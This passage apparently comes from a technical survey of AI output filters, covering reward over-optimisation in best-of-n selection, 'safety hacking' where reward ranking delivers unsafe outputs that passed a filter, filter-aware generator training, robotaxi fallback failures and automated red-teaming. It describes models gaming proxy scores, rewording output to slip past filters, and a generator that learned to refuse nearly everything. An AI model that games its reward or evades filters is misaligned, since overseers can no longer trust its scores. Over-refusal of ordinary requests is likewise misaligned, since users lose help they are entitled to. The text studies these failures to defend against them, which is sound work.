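The filters described so far made mistakes, but their scores had no influence on the model that produced the text. If a developer uses a score to pick the best of several outputs, or to train the model, outputs that the score overrates become more common. This happens without a deliberate search for such outputs, like the optimiser's search against a toxicity classifier, and without people writing them on purpose, as Redwood's testers did. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps improving but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

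### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n samples. The score can be −φ or come from a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In both cases, a higher score is supposed to mean a better output.

To calculate the KL divergence, rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of n samples lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

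KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln u averages −1/n when best-of-n does the choosing. For n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.84. A filter with a threshold would have to reject about 84% of samples to move the model equally far.

### Why half of the gain can be error

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one unit. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 16 outputs scores about 2.5 units above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so each accounts for half of that gain on average, and the chosen output's true quality is only about 1.25 units above average.

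*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

The developer still benefits in this example, and drawing more samples helps. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs scores 4.6 units above average, and its quality is 2.3 units above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that with errors of this kind, expected quality always rises with the score. Extra samples can make the result worse only if the errors are of another kind.

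Rare but extreme scoring errors are enough to let outputs pass the filter without being good. Suppose one output in 1,000 has only average quality but scores higher than every ordinary output. The other outputs are unchanged.

| Samples drawn | Chance that a misleading output wins | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
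| 5,000 | 99% | less than 0.1 |

With a fixed threshold that half of all outputs pass, by contrast, 0.2% of the accepted outputs are misleading, whether the system needed one try or twenty. The formula for the distribution of accepted outputs, q, includes the threshold but not the number of tries, so retrying doesn't change that distribution for any given prompt. The drawback is a smaller gain, about 0.56 units.

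Raising the threshold, however, has much the same effect as raising n. When it is high enough that only 0.2% of outputs pass, half of the ones that pass are misleading.

### The first careful measurements

Over-optimisation was well known by 2022, but measuring it with human judges would have been expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked how the gold score changed.

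The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 16 samples, it would be gone by about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

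Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn a higher proxy score, gave a similar curve with ln d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the standard, reports that the same curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues think that the gold score falls mainly because selection favours text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The effect was weaker with larger proxies, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

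The gold model only approximates human judgment. An answer that both models score too highly would count as an improvement in this experiment, so real over-optimisation could be worse than the curves show.

### How many samples are too many

Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. It can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is misleading, because in one of the four cases more samples always help.

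The theorem makes it easier to choose n, because a developer who finds a peak knows there isn't a higher one at a larger n. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the peak from a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores. Somebody has to supply the true scores, for example by having people or a much larger model judge the outputs once.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of selection, which draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft version got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

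Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of answering the same prompt. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and n is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C · ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n

Here ε is the typical error of the score on ordinary samples, and C is large if the original model rarely produces the good answers. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so a large error on a rare output matters more as n increases. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases.

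The best n balances the two terms and grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), so a developer who reduces the score's error by a factor of eight can use about four times as many samples.

The amount of training data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. In their simplified model of the problem, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to

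√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model. Once M is the limiting factor, squaring the number of comparisons increases the gain by only about 41%. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with ln n, so in this theory the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Drawing more adds nothing and risks over-optimisation.

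Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best n for each, up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment mainly shows that the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

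### Using rejection to limit over-optimisation

With best-of-n, the same number determines how thoroughly the system searches for good answers and how far it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a form of rejection sampling. They give each output the weight

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets how cautious the method is. The program works as follows:

1. Draw n outputs and find the λ that makes their average weight equal to 1.
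2. Draw another output and accept it with probability w/M, where M is the largest weight any output could have.
3. Repeat step 2 until an output passes. If n outputs fail, return one more sample unchecked.

Outputs that score below λ never pass step 2, and above λ, outputs with higher scores pass more often. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the filter can make an output at most about 11 times as likely, however many samples the program draws, while best-of-1,000 can make one 1,000 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, average quality cannot drop below a certain level as the number of samples increases.

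They tested the method on school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The small model Phi-3-Mini wrote the answers, and four reward models each scored them separately. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single sample.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Cautious rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
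| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse with thousands of samples than with one, and cautious rejection prevented the loss. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did as well as cautious rejection. Choosing a better reward model made more difference than changing the selection method. The comparison favours cautious rejection somewhat, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β.

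*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GSM8K. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n, but it kept improving when the method also discounted high scores.

### Picking the best of the outputs that passed

Many systems draw several outputs, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and deliver the remaining output with the highest reward score. Choosing by reward score loses the main advantage of a fixed threshold, because it can favour outputs that the filter should have rejected.

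In the worked example of screening, 0.21% of accepted outputs were toxic. Suppose the system now picks the best of 16 accepted outputs using a reward model that scores toxic outputs highest, perhaps because they are more direct. If every prompt carries the same risk, 3.4% of the outputs users receive will be toxic, compared with 2% for single samples with no filter.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use "safety hacking" to mean delivering an unsafe output that passed the filter. They prove that its probability can approach 1 as the number of samples grows, even if the filter hardly ever accepts an unsafe output. This happens if, among accepted outputs, very high reward scores are more common for unsafe ones than for safe ones. If 1% of samples are unsafe but still pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the system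 delivers one of them 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

Wachi and colleagues tested this by drawing 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to each of 714 prompts meant to elicit harmful text. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to determine which were unsafe. When they used a reward model called Beaver to choose among the accepted responses, the unsafe share of delivered responses rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. The gap between this share and the share from choosing an accepted response at random grew with the number of samples.

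The increase came from the ranking. With 256 samples, the system had only unsafe responses to choose from in 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, at least one safe response had passed, but an unsafe one had a higher reward score.

When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% as the number of samples rose to 256. The safety of picking the highest-scoring output that passes the filter therefore depends on both the filter's error rate and how the reward model scores the outputs that the filter wrongly accepts.

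Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of cautious selection, which keeps the choice close to a random pick among the accepted outputs. This limits how much the ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove unsafe outputs that passed the filter. Cautious selection did better than best-of-n with Beaver but worse with Skywork, where 8.7% of its responses were unsafe.

### Training a generator to avoid rejection

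A developer can also train the generator so that the filter rejects fewer of its outputs. Sarah Ball and Andreas Haupt argue in *Don't Walk the Line* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that such training often pushes outputs towards the filter's threshold. If the reward depends only on passing, it doesn't increase beyond the threshold, so a harmful answer that the generator has reworded until it barely passes gets the same reward as a harmless one.

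This claim is plausible, but Ball and Haupt have no data on it because none of their experiments trains a generator only to avoid rejection.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. According to the steering formula given earlier, ideal training with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL penalty makes all passing outputs more common by the same factor, so outputs just inside the threshold don't become more common relative to the rest. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, though, and slightly rewording a rejected answer may be the easiest thing for a generator to learn.

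#### Why the threshold is the worst place to be

Ball and Haupt's own method, Boundary Guidance, rewards the generator for outputs that the filter can classify confidently. It rests on a short theorem. Let t be the filter's score for an output, with high scores meaning unsafe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The value of delivering an output never rises as t increases.
- The value of rejecting an output never falls as t increases.
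- The threshold is optimal, so delivering and rejecting are equally valuable there.

The system delivers outputs that score below the threshold and rejects those that score above it. The value of delivering an output can only fall as its score rises toward the threshold, and the value of rejecting one can only rise as its score moves further above it. The system's value is therefore lowest at the threshold.

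The theorem allows the system's value to stay flat. Suppose delivering a harmless output is worth 1, delivering a harmful one is worth −1, and rejecting any output is worth 0. If t is the true probability of harm, delivering is worth 1 − 2t, and the best threshold is 0.5. The system's value is 0.8 at t = 0.1, 0 at the threshold, and still 0 at t = 0.9, where it rejects the output. Making a rejected output more obviously harmful would not change that value.

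The reward that Ball and Haupt use is

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is the score from a reward model and t is the probability, according to Llama Guard 2, that the output is unsafe. The second term is the same for t = 0.1 and t = 0.9, so only u can tell the generator that a helpful answer is better than an obviously harmful one.

#### What the experiments found

Ball and Haupt trained four generators on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and most of the rest were ordinary instructions. They then ran each generator with the filter and had GPT-4.1 rate the results for harmfulness, from 0 to 3, and helpfulness, from 1 to 4. A rejected output counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

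They also trained versions on each half of the reward separately. These are the average harmfulness ratings:

| Generator | Before training | Full reward | \|t − 0.5\| only | u only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The full reward made every generator less harmful and had little effect on helpfulness. For Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04, while helpfulness rose from 2.72 to 2.75. But training this generator on the reward model alone lowered harmfulness just as much, so the threshold term may have contributed nothing. The evidence that the threshold term helps is stronger for Gemma-2-9B, which became slightly more harmful when trained on the reward model alone.

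Few outputs scored near the threshold even before training. Between 80% and 93% of responses to jailbreaks, depending on the generator, scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, as did at least 99% of responses to ordinary prompts. Training raised the figure for jailbreaks to at least 97%, as the reward was designed to do, but it had little room to improve ordinary answers this way.

The smallest generator's rating of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to refuse almost everything when Ball and Haupt trained it on |t − 0.5| alone. A refusal is clearly safe, so it gets nearly the highest possible reward whatever the user asked. On ordinary prompts, the generator's helpfulness fell from 3.14 to 1.24. This is a simple case of over-optimisation, in which the outputs pass the filter easily but are useless.

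Weak filters caused a similar problem for a larger generator. When Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B to avoid the threshold of ShieldGemma-2B instead of Llama Guard 2, harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another version of the reward used the safety score of the prompt. The generator earned more for safer answers if the prompt seemed safe, and more for clearly unsafe answers, which the filter was supposed to catch, if the prompt seemed unsafe. This made three of the four generators more harmful and all of them less helpful. For Qwen2.5-14B, harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and the number of rejected answers rose from 33 to 305. The generators had learned to comply with harmful requests, and the filter didn't catch every answer. One answer that passed the filter was a cheerful list of ways to cheat in a maths exam.

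The positive results are also somewhat fragile. Each comes from a single training run. Training Qwen2.5-7B on |t − 0.5| with PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, did not significantly change either rating. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the generators trained on |t − 0.5| alone as less harmful than before training, but it rated all except the largest as less helpful.

### Filters that are confidently wrong

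Boundary Guidance relies on the filter being right when it is confident. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that if the filter confidently classifies some kind of harmful output as safe, their method might produce more of it. Suppose one harmful answer scores 0.45 and another scores 0.02. Both pass, but the threshold term gives the first a reward of 0.05 and the second 0.48, so training favours the second, which the filter misjudges more badly.

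Redwood's filter wrongly passed a text in which a character dies instantly. A generator that learned to write in that style would look excellent by the filter's scores, because nearly all its outputs would pass and almost none would be near the threshold.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes a fixed generator. If 2% of outputs that score 0.02 are harmful before training, the share could be much higher once the generator has learned which outputs get such scores. Ball and Haupt reduce this risk in their evaluation by using a judge that played no part in the training, though the judge could miss some of the same harmful outputs as the filter. They leave open what happens if a developer trains the generator with one filter and deploys it with another. A second filter that makes different mistakes might catch outputs that the generator has learned to get past the first.

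## Vehicles, robots and live chat, where withholding an output has a cost

The filters described so far could reject an output because a story generator can draw another sentence and a chatbot can refuse. Jones and colleagues objected that some systems must always act. A moving car keeps moving even if its software rejects every steering command. A system that rejects outputs needs a safe fallback, and if it redraws them, it also needs enough time to do so.

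Suppose a robot needs a new command every 100 milliseconds, and generating and scoring one takes 40 milliseconds, so there is time for two tries. If 90% of commands pass and the tries are independent, both fail 1% of the time, and the robot uses its fallback about once every ten seconds. A chatbot with the same pass rate and time for five independent tries would use its fallback once in 100,000 answers.

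The harm a fallback does also affects how strict the filter should be. If an output causes harm H with probability t, and the fallback causes harm F, rejecting is better only when t·H is greater than F, so the best threshold for t is F/H. A chatbot's refusal usually does little harm, so its threshold can be low. A stopped car does little harm on an empty street but much more at a busy junction, so no fixed threshold suits both.

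Two accidents with driverless cars show how fallbacks go wrong. In both, the car had stopped normal driving and switched to a backup behaviour, though neither involved a program that redrew rejected samples.

### A car that moved when it should have stayed still

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

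The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. After a collision, the software could make the car stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, which side of the car had hit it, and how severe the collision seemed. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side impact, and chose to pull over.

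A mapping error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

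The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the software should at least have needed their approval before moving the car again.

A different fallback ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the software treated this as a fault that required a stop. It never detected that someone was under the car. Without this stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

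Engineers call the aim of such a pullover a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable, stopped state, which need not be the least risky one available. Cruise's pullover was also bound to fail because it relied on the same mistaken interpretation of the scene as the rest of the software. The wheel-speed check worked because it didn't depend on the pedestrian's location.

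Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. It describes an update with which the car would have stayed still.

### Cars that waited for an answer

Waymo, a competitor of Cruise, already had its cars consult remote staff in some situations. When a traffic light has no power, a Waymo car treats the intersection as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that the reply usually comes promptly.

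On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights started to fail around noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at junctions where the lights were out. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

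Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, so the figure overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, seems to confuse stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

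The consequences were still serious. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, and at least three cars that hindered emergency services by delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

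Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation system had worked during smaller outages. It failed when too many cars needed it at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes two and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue. Each waiting car can also trap the cars behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

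A fallback that depends on a shared resource therefore needs enough capacity for the worst hour. If each of 800 cars independently needed help 1% of the time, about eight would be waiting at any moment, and there would almost never be more than 20. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason.

Waymo's main fix was to reduce how often its cars contact remote staff. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, and they get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that cars notified of an outage don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

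That helps with blackouts, but other events can still leave many cars stuck. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on July 4, and that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November the company again paused its service in the city because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

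A rule that a car must stay put whenever its software is unsure would have prevented the dragging in 2023, but a similar rule held up an ambulance in 2025. Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard, and says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably shouldn't count as fully automated.

### Correcting an action instead of rejecting it

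Robots often use a safety filter that avoids the need for a separate fallback most of the time. If the model proposes an unsafe action u₀, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe action u:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to u being safe

An action here is a list of numbers, such as the speed of a robot's hand in each direction, and ‖u − u₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes to those numbers. If u₀ is safe, the filter doesn't change it.

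To define "safe", engineers commonly use a control barrier function, h(x). It measures the safety margin in the robot's current state x, for example its distance from an obstacle, and is negative if the state is unsafe. The constraint is

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

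Suppose h is the distance from the robot's hand to a cup, and α(h) is 2h per second. The hand may then approach at up to 20 cm per second when it is 10 cm away, and at up to 2 cm per second when it is 1 cm away. It never touches the cup, because its permitted speed falls to zero as the distance does. If the model outputs a movement of 30 cm per second towards the cup and 10 cm per second sideways when the hand is 10 cm away, the filter reduces the speed towards the cup to 20 cm per second and keeps the sideways movement.

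In general, let v be the proposed speed towards the obstacle and n a direction of length 1 pointing away from it. The solution in this example is

u = u₀ + max(0, v − 2h) · n

This takes a single calculation instead of repeated draws. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) calls control barrier functions "computationally fast and minimally invasive".

Correcting also produces a different distribution from rejecting. Rejection spreads the unsafe plans' probability over the safe plans in proportion to their original probabilities, while correction moves it to the edge of the safe region. Suppose a model plans to reach straight through the cup 80% of the time and around it 20% of the time. Rejecting the unsafe plans takes five tries on average and always sends the hand around. Correcting takes only one try, but if the plan doesn't change, the hand creeps up to the cup and gets stuck 80% of the time.

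The method needs a meaningful distance between actions, so it suits robots better than chatbots. There is no obvious way to calculate the nearest harmless sentence to an insult, although a system can ask a model to rewrite the insult. The constraint can also have no solution, for example if the motors are too weak to stop the arm in time, and the robot then needs a fallback. If the cameras miss an obstacle, h is wrong and the guarantee doesn't cover that obstacle.

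#### What corrections do to a robot's later actions

When a program rejects a text and redraws, the prompt stays the same, but a corrected action moves the robot somewhere the model's own action would not have taken it, and the model has to continue from there. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a real robot arm. Two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm while obstacles blocked its usual path.

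These models learn by imitating human demonstrations. If every demonstration follows nearly the same path, the model has no examples to imitate once the filter pushes the arm off that path. The arm may avoid the obstacle but fail to finish the task.

Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations the same but made them more varied. In one version, people completed the task without obstacles, along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right. In another, they went above or around obstacles. The filter ran only when the trained model was in use.

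The share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 0% for ordinary models to 90% in the best case. This suggests that a safety filter works much better if developers prepare the model for its corrections.

Huang and colleagues also prove that mixing in new demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations the robot will encounter with the filter. The proof assumes that the new demonstrations are closer to those situations than the old ones are, and that the situations stay fixed, though retraining the model changes where the robot goes. These assumptions make the proof weaker evidence than the experiment.

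Another option is to brake along the planned path, which keeps the robot in familiar positions. But if an obstacle blocks the path, braking can't get the robot around it.

### What filters cost in live chat

A chatbot can usually refuse safely, but its filters still take computation and time, and they block some requests that the model would have answered well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for a filter called Constitutional Classifiers, which blocks help with chemical, biological and other weapons.

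The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the output. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the computation from the average lengths of 1,000 real inputs and outputs.

Its successor works in two stages. A small classifier called a linear probe scores every exchange using the internal activations the model already produces as it writes. If the score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. About 5.5% of the traffic was sent to the larger classifier and 0.05% was flagged for refusal, so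 more than 99% of the exchanges that reached the second stage were not flagged. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to computation when applied to Claude Opus 4.0.

If the first stage uses a fraction c of the computation that the second uses, and passes on a fraction e of the traffic, the total is (c + e) times the computation needed to run the second stage on everything. In an earlier design, c was about a third and e about 10%, for a total of 43%. The probe reduces c almost to zero, because it needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate model. The total is then about 5.5%, an eighth of 43%, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

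A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the probe's threshold can be low. But the two-stage design probably doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, already far below 0.38%.

#### Text that the user has already read

Chatbots normally show an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that needs the complete output would have to hold the text back until the model finished. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer would appear after ten seconds, and a single redraw would make that twenty. If the system instead shows the text as the model writes it, it can delete a harmful answer afterward, but the user may already have read it.

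Streaming also limits redrawing, because the system can redraw only what follows the text the user has already seen. In the earlier A/B example, rejecting whole outputs cuts the share that begin with A from 90% to about 9%. If the user sees the first letter before the system can reject the output, 90% of answers still begin with A, and each of those needs 100 tries on average to find an acceptable continuation.

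Cunningham and colleagues therefore score the text as the model writes it, and one flag blocks everything after it, so the probe has to score unfinished text. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so that the probe can score the shared opening as safe. They also average the scores over neighbouring tokens to stop one odd word from ending an answer.

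Every token checked is another chance for a false alarm. If each token in a 500-token answer independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of a false flag, the system would stop 0.5% of harmless answers, ten times the refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues measured. In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the actual rate would be lower.

The filter also has to keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time the filter takes per decision by the time the model takes per token. If the ratio is below 1, the filter can stop the next token before the user sees it. If the filter is slower than the model, the system has to hold text back, and the answer appears at the filter's speed.

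*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system checks each sentence before releasing it. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits 0.4 seconds for a 20-token sentence, plus the time for the check. *SentGuard* argues that judging a complete thought makes the filter's decisions more stable than checking single tokens. But the system can't take back sentences it has already released, so if an answer becomes harmful only when several sentences are combined, the user will already have all but the last.

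### Whether auditing avoids these costs

Repairing a model before release adds no delay afterwards. With Cruise's update, for example, choosing the right response to a collision need not take longer than choosing the wrong one. But finding the failure in time is difficult. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, five million miles of test driving would have had a 5% to 39% chance of producing at least one.

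Simulation can cover rare events more cheaply. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations to find out when the problem could recur, but by then it knew what to look for. Koopman reports that staff discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through this impact used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". An automated search doesn't need a person to think of the scenario, which was the original reason for searching GPT-2. It would still need a simulator that reproduced what the lidar could detect of someone so close to the car.

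The Waymo failure would have been hard to find for a different reason. An auditing objective φ(x, o) scores one output at a time, and a car that waits briefly for confirmation at one dark junction would get a good score. The danger appeared only when hundreds of cars waited for the same remote assistants. To find it, an auditor would have had to simulate the whole fleet together with those assistants. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency planning that accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed, so such a test was plausible.

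A well-designed chat filter can add as little as 1% to the computation, so leaving it out now saves little. Cars and robots need a fallback even after a thorough audit, because some failures will remain, so developers should audit the fallback too. A search that scored only normal driving could have missed both the Cruise and Waymo failures, since Cruise's pullover began after a collision and Waymo's queue formed while the cars were standing still.

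## Finding rare behaviour by sampling and discarding

Simulating a fleet of cars or thousands of conversations produces far more material than anyone can read, so an auditor needs a score to pick out the failures. The simplest way to use the score is collecting, which means keeping only the outputs that score high. Every true positive is something the unmodified model produced, but the number of samples needed grows very large when the behaviour is rare.

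### Half a million questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used this approach on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They gave a language model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and sampled until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot answered them, and a smaller model scored each answer for offensiveness. This classifier also read the question, because classifiers that ignored the conversation, such as Perspective, had been inaccurate.

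The classifier flagged 3.7% of the answers as offensive, which gave the auditors 18,444 examples. They then tried to raise that rate by changing how the model wrote its questions. When they showed it five earlier questions at a time, mostly ones with high-scoring answers, the classifier flagged more of the answers, and the questions were about as varied. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for questions that drew offensive answers, raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

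An auditor who reads the hits from 1,000 such questions will see the same weakness repeatedly. Plain sampling gives only about 37 hits per 1,000 questions, but they cover more subjects. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model can reduce this trade-off, and it produced questions about as varied and as provocative as those of paid human testers.

Perez and colleagues advise that if a classifier produces many false positives, auditors should treat the outputs it flags only as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a chatbot's reply that cats cannot be friends with humans, which the paper's classifier rated 98.7% likely to be toxic even though it isn't.

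### A one-in-a-million behaviour

False hits matter much more when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs with probability p, the chance that n samples contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so an auditor needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one example. The table assumes a judge that catches every true example and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other outputs.

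| How often the behaviour occurs | Samples needed | True examples expected | False hits expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 | 3,000 |

In the last row, someone who spends 30 seconds on each hit needs 25 hours to find the three real ones. A second judge with the same error rate would leave about three false hits if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If it repeated a tenth of the first judge's mistakes, 300 false hits would remain.

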